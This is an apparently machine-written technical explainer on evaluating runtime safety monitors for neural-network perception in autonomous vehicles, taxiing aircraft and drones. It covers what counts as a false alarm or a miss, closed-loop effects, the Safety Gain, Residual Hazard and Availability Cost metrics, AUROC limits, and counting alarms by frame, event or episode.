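# Measuring the false-alarm and miss rates of runtime monitors for learned perception in closed-loop operation

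## What is an assumption monitor, and what counts as a false alarm or a miss?

Many vehicles, aircraft and robots use a neural network to perceive their surroundings. The network uses camera images to estimate something, such as the aircraft's position on a runway or the distance to a pedestrian, and a controller acts on that estimate. Engineers can't test the network on every image it will meet, so their case for the system's safety assumes that certain conditions will hold in operation, such as the weather staying within certain limits or the estimated position never being more than half a metre from the true one. An assumption monitor is a check that runs alongside the system and raises an alarm when such a condition appears to fail. The alarm triggers a fallback, such as braking, switching to another sensor or handing control to a person.

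A false alarm occurs when a monitor raises an alarm while the condition still holds, and a miss occurs when it raises none after the condition has failed. Both rates are hard to measure, partly because these systems run in closed loop, meaning that their outputs change the inputs they receive next. For example, a steering error moves the camera, so the next image differs from the one a fixed recording would have supplied. A more basic difficulty is that researchers disagree about what a monitor should detect.

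### From image to fallback

A much-studied example is TaxiNet, a neural network from Boeing that guides a taxiing aircraft along the runway centreline. From each image of a camera on the right wing, the network estimates the cross-track error (how many metres the aircraft is to the side of the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between its heading and the centreline). Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, ran the system in a flight simulator with a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres per second. A simple controller turned the two estimates into a rate of turn:

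$$u = \tan(-0.74\,\hat{p}_x - 0.44\,\hat{\theta})$$

where $\hat{p}_x$ is the estimated cross-track error and $\hat{\theta}$ the estimated heading error.

Under this formula, a constant error in the cross-track estimate shifts the position where the aircraft settles by the same amount in the opposite direction. An aircraft running parallel to the centreline has no heading error, so it stops turning only where the estimated cross-track error is also zero. If the network always places the aircraft half a metre too far to the left, the aircraft settles half a metre to the right of the centreline.

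According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Suppose that the designers allow a third of that distance for perception error and keep the rest for gusts, bumps and slow steering. This split is invented, but some such split has to exist. The perception error bound is then 0.5 m. This is the largest perception error the controller is designed to tolerate, and the safety argument depends on the assumption that the error stays below it. Nobody can check this assumption directly during operation, because that would require knowing the true position, which is what the network is used to estimate, so the monitor has to rely on indirect signs.

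Chakraborty and colleagues trained a second network as the monitor. It takes the same image as the first and returns a score between 0 and 1, which is meant to be high for images that lead to a failure. The monitor raises an alarm when the score is at or above a threshold. They tried two fallbacks. One replaced the camera's estimate with a noisy position of the kind GPS would give. The other reduced the aircraft's speed by 0.01 metres per second for each flagged image and returned control to the normal controller as soon as an image was not flagged. The system ran at 25 cycles a second, so at one image per cycle, a full stop from 5 metres per second takes 500 flagged images in a row, or 20 seconds and about 50 m of runway. An alarm 10 m before the aircraft leaves the runway would be correct but nearly useless, because the aircraft could not stop in time.

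### The four outcomes and the rates

In an example with invented counts, such a system takes 1,000 images and a survey instrument records the true position for each, so we can check afterwards whether the error was above the half-metre bound.

| | Error above the bound | Error within the bound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 (correct alarms) | 95 (false alarms) | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 (misses) | 855 (correct silence) | 865 |
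| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of bad images that raise an alarm, 40 of 50, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of good images that raise an alarm, 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 40 of 135, or about 30%. A monitor that raises an alarm on only one good image in ten can still have about seven false alarms in every ten, because good images are so much more common than bad ones.

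Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is 89.5% in this table. A monitor that never raised an alarm would reach 95%, so accuracy alone is a poor measure. Recall alone can also mislead. Chakraborty and colleagues lowered their threshold from the conventional 0.5 to 0.019 to raise recall. On clear evening images of a runway at San Francisco, which the monitor's training data did not include, recall rose from 99.4% to 99.9%, but accuracy fell from 84.8% to 72.3%. Almost no misses remained, so nearly all the wrong decisions must have been false alarms, and these occurred on more than a quarter of the images.

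Since every threshold gives a different pair of rates, researchers often summarize the score itself with one number, usually the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen bad input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. The name is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold. For example, if three bad images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four good images score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, there are twelve pairs of one bad and one good image. The bad image at 0.9 outscores all four good ones, the one at 0.6 outscores three, and the one at 0.3 outscores two. Nine of the twelve pairs are therefore in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

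An AUROC does not determine the error rates at any particular threshold. If the scores of the three bad images change to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.15, the AUROC is still nine twelfths. With a threshold of 0.8, this second monitor catches two of the three bad images with no false alarms, which the first monitor cannot do at any threshold. But to catch all three, the second monitor has to flag three of the four good images, while the first has to flag only two. Which monitor is better depends on how serious a miss is, which the AUROC does not measure.

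### Five versions of the truth

All of these figures depend on the condition that defines the table's columns, which here is the error bound. A different condition would change every rate, even if the monitor and its alarms stayed the same.

The choice hardly comes up for simpler machines. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of a factory robot that must not collide with a human. Its monitor can compare the robot's braking distance with the distance a laser measures to the nearest obstacle. Engineers can't write such a direct rule for camera pixels, so they have to choose among several stand-ins. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes the taxiing hazard as a chain of events in which obscured centreline markings can lead to a sideways offset beyond the allowed limit, which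 can lead to the aircraft leaving the side of the runway. Engineers can define the "truth" at almost any link in such a chain.

The earliest link is the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car built for the European market, where a Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A breach of the ODD is easy to establish when a sensor measures the relevant condition, but it doesn't show whether the network's output was right.

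A second candidate is the out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one unlike the data on which the model was trained. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, note that the field has no generally accepted definition of OOD. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, show the difficulty by brightening the test images of a standard set of small photographs. The network classified 93.7% of the originals correctly, 80.4% at double the brightness, 55.2% at triple and 37.9% at quadruple. Nothing in the data marks the point at which the images become OOD. If the images at double brightness count as OOD, a perfect OOD monitor rejects about four correct answers among them for every wrong one it stops.

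Guérin and colleagues conclude that one should score a monitor by whether the model was wrong. They call an input on which the model errs "out of model scope". They used the known labels of 27 out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets to simulate a perfect OOD detector, and counted how many errors of two image classifiers it would have caught. On test sets made of object classes absent from the classifiers' training data, which is the easiest case, the median share of errors caught was below 93%. On altered images, such as blurred or brightened ones, the detector caught a smaller share and also rejected many images that the classifiers had got right. This is strong evidence against using OOD labels to measure safety, because better OOD detection could not prevent these missed errors or needless rejections.

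Their argument applies to taxiing only if someone chooses how large an error counts as wrong, because an estimated position, unlike a classifier's answer, is always off by some amount. Object detection also needs a tolerance. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) accept a predicted runway outline only if its overlap with the true outline is at least 70% of the area that the two cover together, whereas the common standard is 50%. Some detections that are correct under the common standard are therefore errors under the stricter one, and if the monitor raises no alarm on those images, it has missed them.

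The perception error bound is a fourth version of the truth, with a tolerance derived from the controller. The fifth is harm itself. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, computed the set of all positions and headings from which the aircraft, steering by TaxiNet, would run off the runway within eight seconds. They labeled every image from inside this set bad and every other image good, regardless of the network's error on it. These labels disagreed with labels based on the size of the error, because the aircraft recovered from some positions where the error was large and ran off the runway from others where it was small. Changing the error threshold did not remove the disagreement.

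Later work by Chakraborty and colleagues shows how this happens. From one starting position in the morning, the network's estimate followed a stripe at the side of the runway instead of the centreline, and the aircraft left the runway. At night the stripe was too dark to mislead the network, and the aircraft taxied safely from the same position.

### One image, several labels

In an example with three taxiing images, the ODD covers only dry weather, the training data contain no rain, the network's specification allows an error of 0.2 m, and the perception error bound is 0.5 m. Image A shows light rain, and the network's estimate is off by only 0.1 m. Image B shows a dry, familiar runway, and the estimate is off by 0.7 m, but the next estimates are good and the controller recovers. Image C also shows a dry, familiar runway, and the estimate is off by 0.3 m, but the errors grow over the following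 images and the aircraft leaves the runway.

| What counts as bad | A: rain, 0.1 m | B: dry, 0.7 m, recovers | C: dry, 0.3 m, leaves runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | bad | good | good |
| OOD input | bad | good | good |
| Model wrong (over 0.2 m) | good | bad | bad |
| Error bound exceeded (over 0.5 m) | good | bad | good |
| Harm follows | good | good | bad |

An alarm on image A, the rainy image, is correct by the first two rows and false by the other three. The first two rows agree only because the designers excluded rain from both the ODD and the training data. If the designers included rain in the ODD but collected no rainy images, image A would be inside the ODD and still OOD.

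The effect on the rates can be large. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 images in the earlier example show rain, and that the monitor raised an alarm on 75 of those, of which 15 had an error above the bound and 60 did not. With the error bound as the truth, the true-positive rate was 80%, the false-positive rate 10% and the precision 30%. With the ODD as the truth, the monitor caught 75 of the 100 rainy images and raised 60 false alarms on the 900 dry ones, so the true-positive rate is 75%, the false-positive rate 6.7% and the precision 56%. The monitor looks much more trustworthy, although its alarms are the same. The 10 dry images with an excessive error and no alarm, which were misses in the first table, now count as true negatives.

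### ODD, OOD and out-of-model-scope monitors

The same three terms also name kinds of monitor, which causes much confusion. Dario and colleagues give the clearest division so far, using the example of a network that finds the runway during a landing. An ODD monitor checks stated rules, usually with data from additional sensors; theirs tests whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie within a normal approach. An OOD monitor uses only the input and flags images whose brightness or other simple properties are rare in the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks the network's internal values or output for signs of an error, so it can run only after the network has processed the image, while the other two can run before.

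Their division also counts an input as an OOD threat only if it lies inside the ODD, so that each threat belongs to one kind of monitor. If a system's ODD excludes rain, a rainy image is an ODD violation, not an OOD threat. Hodge and colleagues use OOD more broadly, to cover the Chinese sign outside the ODD, a rare sign that appears in too few training images, and a sign that the model failed to learn despite having the data. Detection rates for "OOD inputs" from the two works therefore cannot be compared directly.

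A monitor also can't always check everything it is built to catch. The ODD in the landing example requires clear daylight without rain or fog, but the image collection has no weather records, so the ODD monitor checks only the geometry of the approach. It would pass a rainy image from a normal approach. Under the written ODD, that is a miss. But Dario and colleagues score all three kinds of monitor against the network's errors, so if the network finds the runway despite the rain, the monitor was correct not to raise an alarm. Their scores, Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost, are the shares of all images that are correct alarms, misses and false alarms, respectively, in this sense. Scoring every monitor against the same errors makes them comparable, but an ODD monitor that had weather data and followed its specification would get a false alarm for every rainy image on which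 the network was right.

### Choosing a truth for an assumption monitor

It makes sense to judge an assumption monitor against the condition that the safety argument uses. If that condition is the error bound, a false alarm is an alarm raised while the error is within the bound, and one can check this for each image where a more accurate position is available. The misses that matter most for safety are hazardous misses, which are violations that can lead to harm and don't trigger a timely alarm. Counting them requires tracking what the aircraft does next, because some violations, such as image B in the table, harm nobody.

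Gupta and colleagues argue convincingly against labels based on error alone, and in effect they drop the error bound and use harm for everything. But harm labels have problems of their own. They depend on the whole system, so retuning the controller can change an image's label even though the image is the same. They also mix perception failures with other failures. Close to the edge of the runway, the aircraft cannot turn fast enough to stay on it, however good the estimate, so every image from there counts as bad. The monitor of Chakraborty and colleagues learned to flag images taken close to the edge. That is useful for safety, but it means the monitor's score partly reflects how well it detects the aircraft's position rather than the network's errors. Harm labels can also differ between two nearly identical images at the border between safe and unsafe positions, where the monitor's mistakes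 were concentrated.

Keeping both labels also helps when they disagree. Suppose an aircraft leaves the runway although the perception error never exceeded the half-metre bound and the controller worked as designed. The monitor raised no alarm, which is correct under the error-bound label but a miss under the harm label. Lowering the monitor's threshold might hide the problem while producing more alarms, but the fault is in the bound itself, because the controller could not cope with errors of that size as the designers had promised.

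## Why can a monitor score well on a dataset and badly in closed loop?

If a monitor flags frame 50 of a recorded drive, frame 51 stays the same, so an evaluator can mark every frame as a separate right or wrong decision. In operation, the alarm triggers a fallback, which affects whether anyone is harmed, how far the vehicle gets and what its camera records next. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, scored the same monitor both ways and got very different results. They also introduced the metrics Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost, which Dario and colleagues later applied to runway detection.

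### Safety and mission returns

The metrics start from two scores for every moment of a run. The mission reward $r^M(z)$ measures progress in the state $z$, which covers the system and its surroundings. The safety reward $r^S(z)$ measures how safe that state is, so it is high for a car driving normally and very low for a car hitting a pedestrian. The return of a prediction is the sum of the rewards that follow it until the end of the episode, meaning one complete run of $T$ steps:

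$$R^{S}_{f}(x_t)=\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} r^{S}\big(z_k \mid f(x_t)\big), \qquad R^{M}_{f}(x_t)=\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} r^{M}\big(z_k \mid f(x_t)\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ and $f$ is the perception model. An alarm changes what the system does next, so the model with its monitor, $(f,m)$, has returns of its own. So does $f^*$, an imaginary model that always perceives correctly. The three metrics are average differences between these returns, weighted by the probability $p(x)$ of each input in the ODD, $\mathcal{D}$:

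$$SG=\int_{\mathcal{D}} p(x)\left(R^{S}_{(f,m)}(x)-R^{S}_{f}(x)\right)dx$$

$$RH=\int_{\mathcal{D}} p(x)\left(R^{S}_{f^*}(x)-R^{S}_{(f,m)}(x)\right)dx$$

$$AC=\int_{\mathcal{D}} p(x)\left(R^{M}_{f}(x)-R^{M}_{(f,m)}(x)\right)dx$$

Safety Gain (SG) is the hazard that the monitor removes, Residual Hazard (RH) is the hazard that remains, and Availability Cost (AC) is the mission performance lost. SG and RH add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor, so the sum is the same for every monitor. SG is negative if the alarms add more hazard than they remove.

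Nobody can compute these integrals for a real vehicle, because that would require knowing how every run continues after every image. Guerin and colleagues therefore average over a labeled dataset and use approximate returns. In the simplest approximation, the safety return is 0 if the model is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm, and 1 otherwise. The mission return is 0 if the model is right and the monitor raises an alarm, and 1 otherwise. With these returns, the three metrics are the shares of correct alarms, misses and false alarms that Dario and colleagues report, so the taxiing example has an SG of 0.04, an RH of 0.01 and an AC of 0.095. Dividing the SG by the share of bad images gives the recall. This approximation assumes that all errors are equally dangerous and that a false alarm affects only the image on which it occurs.

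The choice of returns matters even without a closed loop. Guerin and colleagues changed the lighting of 10,000 small test photographs and compared two monitors. One used features from the image classifier, and the other used features from a separate network trained only to reproduce images. When the monitors were scored on the classifier's errors, the one using the separate network had the higher SG (0.184 against 0.074), but also about twice the AC (0.304 against 0.154). The higher AC makes sense because the separate network's features contain no information about the classifier's answers. When the monitors were scored on whether an image had altered lighting, the same monitor again had a much higher SG, but this only shows that it was better at recognizing altered images.

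### The pedestrian experiment

In the closed-loop test, run in the driving simulator CARLA, a car drives along a city street, and after a few seconds a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car brakes if its object detector places a pedestrian inside a critical region ahead. The monitor has two checks. One raises an alarm when the image contrast falls below a threshold, as it might in fog. The other raises an alarm when detections are inconsistent from frame to frame, for example when an object suddenly appears in front of the car.

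Guerin and colleagues ran this scenario 53 times for 220 steps each, with 12 kinds of image perturbation, most at several strengths. These included smoke, rain, sun flare, noise, missing patches and shifted pixels. They then scored the monitor once by the detector's errors on each frame and once by accidents and running time.

| Scored by | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
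| Detector errors on each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and running time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

In the first row, the detector was wrong on about 25% of frames, and the monitor flagged three-quarters of those. It raised false alarms on only 6.5% of all frames. In the second row, 15% of the runs, or about eight, would have ended in an accident without the monitor. The monitor prevented half of these accidents but reduced the car's running time by 80%.

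Most of that loss comes from the experiment's rule that the first alarm stops the car and ends the run, with every remaining step counted as lost. An 80% loss is 176 of 220 steps, so the monitored car moved for at most 44 steps on average. The monitor flagged about 25% of frames, 18.7% where the detector was wrong and 6.5% where it was right. If each alarm had lost only the frame on which it occurred, and if both scorings cover the same frames, the loss could not have been more than about 25%. At least 55 of the 80 percentage points therefore come from frames on which the monitor raised no alarm. Correct alarms could account for up to 19 more, because the car stops for them too, although they don't count as errors in the frame score.

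A real car would usually drive on after a needless stop, so 80% is a poor guide to how much this monitor would disrupt driving on a real road. The same rule also makes the monitor look safer than it is. An alarm early in the run, even long before the pedestrian appears, prevents the accident because the car never gets there. The simulated car also stops from one frame to the next, so any alarm before the collision prevents it.

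The monitor still failed to prevent about four accidents, and under these rules it can't have raised any alarm before those collisions. A monitor that misses a quarter of bad frames independently of each other has less than a one in a million chance of missing ten in a row, so the misses must have been concentrated in particular runs. One likely case is a perturbation that hides the pedestrian from the detector but leaves the contrast normal, so the monitor has no low contrast or sudden detection to find. The fall from three-quarters of errors caught to half of accidents prevented is therefore more worrying than the 80%, although with so few accidents, preventing one more or one fewer would change that half to 63% or 38%.

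### When a false alarm is itself dangerous

In the pedestrian scenario, a false alarm causes a delay but harms nobody. Guerin and colleagues' third experiment used a system from *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) for a drone that has lost its position over a city and must land. The drone takes a picture from about 50 m, and a neural network labels each pixel with a class such as road, building, tree or low vegetation. The network works on a lower-resolution image because the full one would take about a minute. The software then ranks the landing areas that contain no roads, cars or buildings. The monitor runs the network again at full resolution on a small patch around the best candidate. If it finds a road, car or building pixel there, it rejects the candidate and checks the next one in the same way. If no candidate passes, the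 drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is, which may be above a road.

The test used 420 images, made up of 70 originals and five perturbed versions of each. When each candidate was scored separately, SG was 0.805 and RH was 0.195. These add up to 1, so they appear to be shares of the unsafe candidates, which would mean the monitor rejected four in five of them. When only the place where the drone would actually land was scored, SG was 0.108 and RH was 0.212, so the monitor removed only about a third of the hazard. AC does not apply here because the mission is only to land safely.

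The difference comes from good sites that the monitor rejects. A landing place scores 0 if it contains any forbidden pixel. Otherwise the score depends on the ground. With the weights of the original landing system, low vegetation scores 1 and trees score 0.5. Suppose the best candidate is a meadow and the monitor wrongly rejects it. If the next candidate is a group of trees, the false alarm reduces safety by 0.5. If there is no other candidate and the parachute comes down on a road, the false alarm reduces safety by 1. Scoring each candidate separately records neither loss, because it counts only the unsafe candidates that the monitor accepts.

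### Thresholds that nobody would use

A dataset score can also mislead before any fallback comes into play. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of safety in robotic manipulation, writes the AUROC as an integral over all false-positive rates (FPR):

$$\text{AUROC}=\int_0^1 \text{TPR}(\text{FPR})\, d\text{FPR}$$

where TPR is the true-positive rate. Every false-positive rate between 0 and 1 counts equally, including those no operator would accept. If operators can accept at most 0.5%, only a strip of width 0.005 matters to them, and it contributes at most 0.005 to the AUROC.

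AUROC can rank a useless monitor above an excellent one. A monitor that catches no failures until its false-positive rate reaches 0.5%, and all of them above that, has an AUROC of 0.995, but it is useless if the acceptable rate is below 0.5%. Another monitor that catches 90% of failures with no false alarms, and ranks the remaining 10% no better than chance, has an AUROC of only 0.95.

*RAPT* (2026), a study of out-of-distribution detection for humanoid robots, reports the true-positive rate at the threshold where 0.5% of good episodes raise a false alarm. In simulation, its monitor beat earlier methods on both this rate and AUROC, and its lead was larger on this rate. The rate at a single threshold is more useful than AUROC, but it still depends on the simulated episodes resembling real ones, and it doesn't show what happens after the alarm.

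Researchers have also tried scoring monitors against driving outcomes instead of OOD labels. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) built a driving benchmark that scores detection by how strongly a model's uncertainty correlates with traffic infractions. They measured uncertainty as the disagreement among several networks about how likely an expert driver would be to follow a given path. A correlation has no threshold either, so they separately measured how often the car completed its manoeuvres in unfamiliar scenes.

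### Errors with unequal consequences

Sinha and colleagues argue that roboticists should judge OOD data by its effect on the whole system, not by how much it reduces one model's accuracy. In one of their examples, a delivery drone fails to detect an unfamiliar bird far away. This is much less likely to cause a crash than failing to detect a nearby tree, but a frame-level score counts each as one missed object. Guerin and colleagues similarly argue that mistaking a 30 speed limit sign for a 20 is less serious than mistaking a stop sign for a 30.

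Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, scored monitors separately on all missed objects and on hazardous misses, meaning missed cars in the region straight ahead. Their own monitor uses the weather, road type, time of day and image quality to predict whether the detector will miss something. Its rules are fuzzy, meaning they assign conditions to overlapping categories by degree. On recorded driving images, they compared it with several standard classifiers and with random alarms.

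The fuzzy monitor flagged 3.2% of the frames. Scored by missed objects of any kind, slightly more than half of these alarms were correct. Scored by hazardous misses, every one was false, and SG was exactly zero. The results for all the monitors on hazardous misses, converted from the published SG, RH and AC, are as follows:

| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | False alarms, share of all frames |
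|---|---|---|
| Random | 40% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 3% |

A monitor that flags a given share of frames at random should catch about the same share of hazardous misses. None of these monitors does clearly better. Even the neural network's 85% is close to the roughly 77% expected from flagging 77% of frames at random, and there were only about a dozen hazardous frames.

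Salvi and colleagues conclude that the fuzzy monitor protects the car without reducing availability much, but their figures don't show that it protects the car. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have the same SG and RH, and no AC. They attribute the low gain to testing only inside an ODD chosen because the detector is reliable there, which left little hazard to remove. That reasonably explains why the test can't show much, but it isn't evidence that the monitor works.

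Their definition of a hazard is also still frame-level, so missing a car ahead in a single image counts as hazardous even if the detector finds the car a tenth of a second later.

### Alarms that come too late

In the same study's scenario, a tracker keeps tracking a car that the detector has already found until the detector misses it nine times in a row. Another five misses then lead to a crash with the stopped car. At ten frames a second, the rate used in the study's safety argument, the 14 misses take 1.4 seconds.

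A frame-level score counts an alarm on any of these 14 frames equally. But an alarm on the first frame leaves more than a second to brake, while an alarm on the last comes too late to prevent the crash. A monitor that flags only the last four frames has higher recall on this sequence (29%) than one that flags only the first frame (7%), although only the second monitor might prevent the crash.

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks robot runs by warning scores taken from inside OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The ranking is done after the runs, and no supervisor acts on the scores. According to the study, a deployment test would have to set thresholds on separate clean data and then measure false alarms, misses and usable lead time, the time between an alarm and the harm it should prevent. How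 much lead time is usable depends on the fallback, since a stationary robot arm can stop much sooner than a taxiing aircraft.

### Alarms and actions that change later inputs

Sinha and colleagues distinguish three timescales on which OOD data affects a robot: the single decision, the episode, and the months over which engineers collect data and retrain the models. Dataset scores mostly cover the single decision and are usually computed as if the inputs were independent, but inputs within an episode are far from independent. A car's training data may mix images from many trips in all kinds of weather, but the car probably meets only one kind on any one trip. If the detector works badly at night, it will work badly all night, and a monitor with the same weakness will miss the detector's errors for just as long. This would explain how all the misses in the CARLA experiment could fall into a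 few runs.

The robot's own behaviour also affects what it sees. Sinha and colleagues describe a drone that flies slowly and cautiously while engineers collect data to model how others around it move. If it later flies aggressively using these models, it creates situations that the data don't cover, and the models can become dangerously inaccurate. Similarly, if engineers set a monitor's threshold on recordings of a cautious vehicle and then let the vehicle drive faster, they can no longer rely on the false-alarm and miss rates from those recordings.

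Alarms add another feedback loop, because the car's response to an alarm changes what the monitor sees next. Suppose a car drives through a patch of fog in a recording, and a contrast monitor flags 200 frames before the air clears. In operation, the car stops at the first of these frames and keeps looking at the same fog, so the alarm stays on and the car doesn't reach the clear road seen later in the recording. The length of the alarm then depends on how long the fog lasts and on whether the car may creep forward during an alarm. Sometimes the loop helps. A car that slows down after a correct alarm may get a sharper view, and the detector may then find the object it had missed, which prevents later errors that the monitor would otherwise have had to catch.

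For the same reason, replaying a recording with the alarms switched on is not enough to establish how a monitor performs in closed loop. After the first alarm that would have changed the vehicle's behaviour, the recording shows a drive that would not have happened.

### When a poor frame score does little harm

A monitor can also score badly on a dataset and well in closed loop. Suppose a detector feeds the tracker from the fuzzy-monitor study and misses a car on 100 isolated frames, then on 14 frames in a row. The tracker bridges all the isolated misses, so only the 14-frame run is dangerous. A monitor that flags only the first three frames of that run catches 3 of 114 errors, less than 3%, but may still prevent a crash. A monitor that flags all 100 isolated errors but none of the 14 in the run has a recall of 88% and does not prevent the crash.

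*FuzzRisk* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence from simulation. Its monitor compares the detector's output with nearby objects found by a separate depth estimate. On recordings of 25 ordinary traffic scenes, the detector missed 1,279 objects, and the depth method found only 382 of them, or 30%. But many missed objects don't matter. In one scene, the detector missed several distant objects, and the monitor rightly kept its risk estimate low. In simulated valet parking, the car slowed down whenever the estimated risk exceeded a threshold, and it avoided more than 80% of collisions. This is weak evidence for the monitor, though, because Liao and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the parking runs, and a car that slowed down all the time might avoid just as many collisions.

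Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide a better-documented comparison in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They tested two versions of a monitor both on recordings and in closed loop. The monitor estimates the risk that the path planned by a driving network will bring the car within a metre of another road user. One version uses only the network's internal values, while the other also uses the predicted paths of other road users relative to the car's own. In closed loop, the car braked to a standstill whenever the estimated risk was high.

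| | Internal values only | With predicted paths |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on recordings | 82.4% | 90.3% |
| Precision when catching half of the collisions, on recordings | 33.5% | 63.1% |
| Collision rate in closed loop (63.9% without a monitor) | 26.5% | 23.7% |

In closed loop, the simpler version prevents nearly as many collisions as the other version, although it does much worse on the recordings. There it raises about two false alarms for every correct one, compared with 0.6 for the other version.

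The choice of scenarios probably explains much of this. The simulated scenarios are near-collisions with obstacles that stand still or come from the side or the front. About half of the samples there are positive, compared with 8% of the recordings. If half of all plans lead to a collision, braking is usually right, and needless stops don't count towards the collision rate. On an ordinary drive, the simpler version would raise more than three times as many false alarms for the same number of collisions caught. So the recordings overstate the difference in safety between the two versions, and the closed-loop test hides the difference in availability. In the simulator, the better version caught half of the collisions with 95% precision, but high precision is easier to reach when half of the samples are positive, so this doesn't mean that it ranks plans better there than on the recordings.

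A closed-loop test can avoid this blind spot by counting both kinds of error in the same runs. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) does this for perception methods that run the same detector on different parts of the camera image. It used 155 simulated routes, each with three versions of the traffic, and counted how often the car failed to brake when it should have and how often it braked hard without need. The paper's new method had the fewest errors of both kinds, although its lead in missed braking was statistically significant only against some of the alternatives. To isolate the effect of perception on braking, a separate program steered the car and set its target speed without information about other road users, and each braking command took effect in the same simulation step. The lack of delay favours every method tested, and the paper describes its results as a measure of braking behaviour,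 not of driving safety.

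## Should alarms and misses be counted by frame, by event or by episode?

Suppose a shadow on the road makes a car's monitor flag 30 images in a row, and the car brakes once. Counting by frame, or single image, gives 30 false alarms. Counting by event, or unbroken run of flagged frames, gives one. An episode is the whole drive, which counts once as having a false alarm even if ten more shadows trigger the monitor. Misses can be counted in the same units. A frame-level miss is a bad frame without an alarm, an event-level miss is a hazard without a timely alarm, and an episode-level miss is a drive that ends in harm without a timely alarm.

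For a car, false alarms per hour is usually the most useful figure, because passengers notice each time the car brakes, not each flagged image. For a landing, the share of approaches with a false alarm is more useful, since one alarm can end the approach. It makes most sense to count misses per hazard, because one timely alarm is enough. But many studies report only frame-level rates, and converting them to the other measures requires additional information.

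### From frames to alarms and drives

Suppose a camera takes $f$ frames a second, the monitor flags a share $p$ of the good frames, and a false alarm lasts $L$ frames on average. If nearly all frames are good, the number of separate false alarms per hour is

$$\frac{3600\,f\,p}{L}$$

At 10 frames a second, a false-positive rate of 0.001 per frame gives 36 false-alarm frames an hour. If each alarm lasts 30 frames, the car raises 1.2 false alarms an hour. If each alarm lasts a single frame, it raises 36, or one every 100 seconds. The frame-level rate is the same in both cases, though few people would accept a car that raised a false alarm every 100 seconds.

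The value of $L$ depends on how the evaluator treats gaps between alarms. An alarm that flickers on and off with every frame for three seconds counts as 15 events if every gap ends an event, although the car would probably brake only once. It makes sense to merge alarms separated by less time than the fallback takes, and to report the maximum gap merged along with the result.

Getting from frames to episodes is harder. If frames were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in $n$ good frames would be

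$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

For the monitor above, the formula gives the third column of this table. The last column assumes instead that alarms last 30 frames and start at random times, at a rate of 1.2 an hour.

| Length of drive | Frames | Chance of a false alarm, independent frames | Chance of a false alarm, 30-frame alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 600 | 45% | 2% |
| 10 minutes | 6,000 | 99.8% | 18% |
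| 1 hour | 36,000 | almost 100% | 70% |

Even the last column may be too high, because alarms also cluster by drive. Over 100 one-hour drives, this monitor flags 3,600 frames. If all of them came from a single six-minute patch of fog, only 1% of the drives would have a false alarm. The same frame-level rate could also come from a monitor that interrupts nearly every drive.

### Correlated noise in satellite navigation

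Engineers in satellite navigation have to convert the false-alert probability allowed over a period into a probability per sample when they set alert thresholds. *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring* (Dunik and Orejas, 2024) studies a monitor in an aircraft's receiver. The monitor computes the position from all satellites and again with one satellite left out, and it raises an alert if the two positions differ by more than a threshold. On approaches down to 200 feet, the probability of a false alert from the vertical position must not exceed 4 × 10⁻⁶ in any 15 seconds. The threshold depends on the probability for each sample, and there is one sample a second.

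The noise changes slowly. Its time constant, the time in which the correlation falls to about 37%, is often around 100 seconds. Because the 15 seconds are shorter than this, a common shortcut is to treat them as a single independent sample and give every sample the whole budget of 4 × 10⁻⁶. If the noise in each of the 15 samples were independent, each could have only a fifteenth of the budget, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷.

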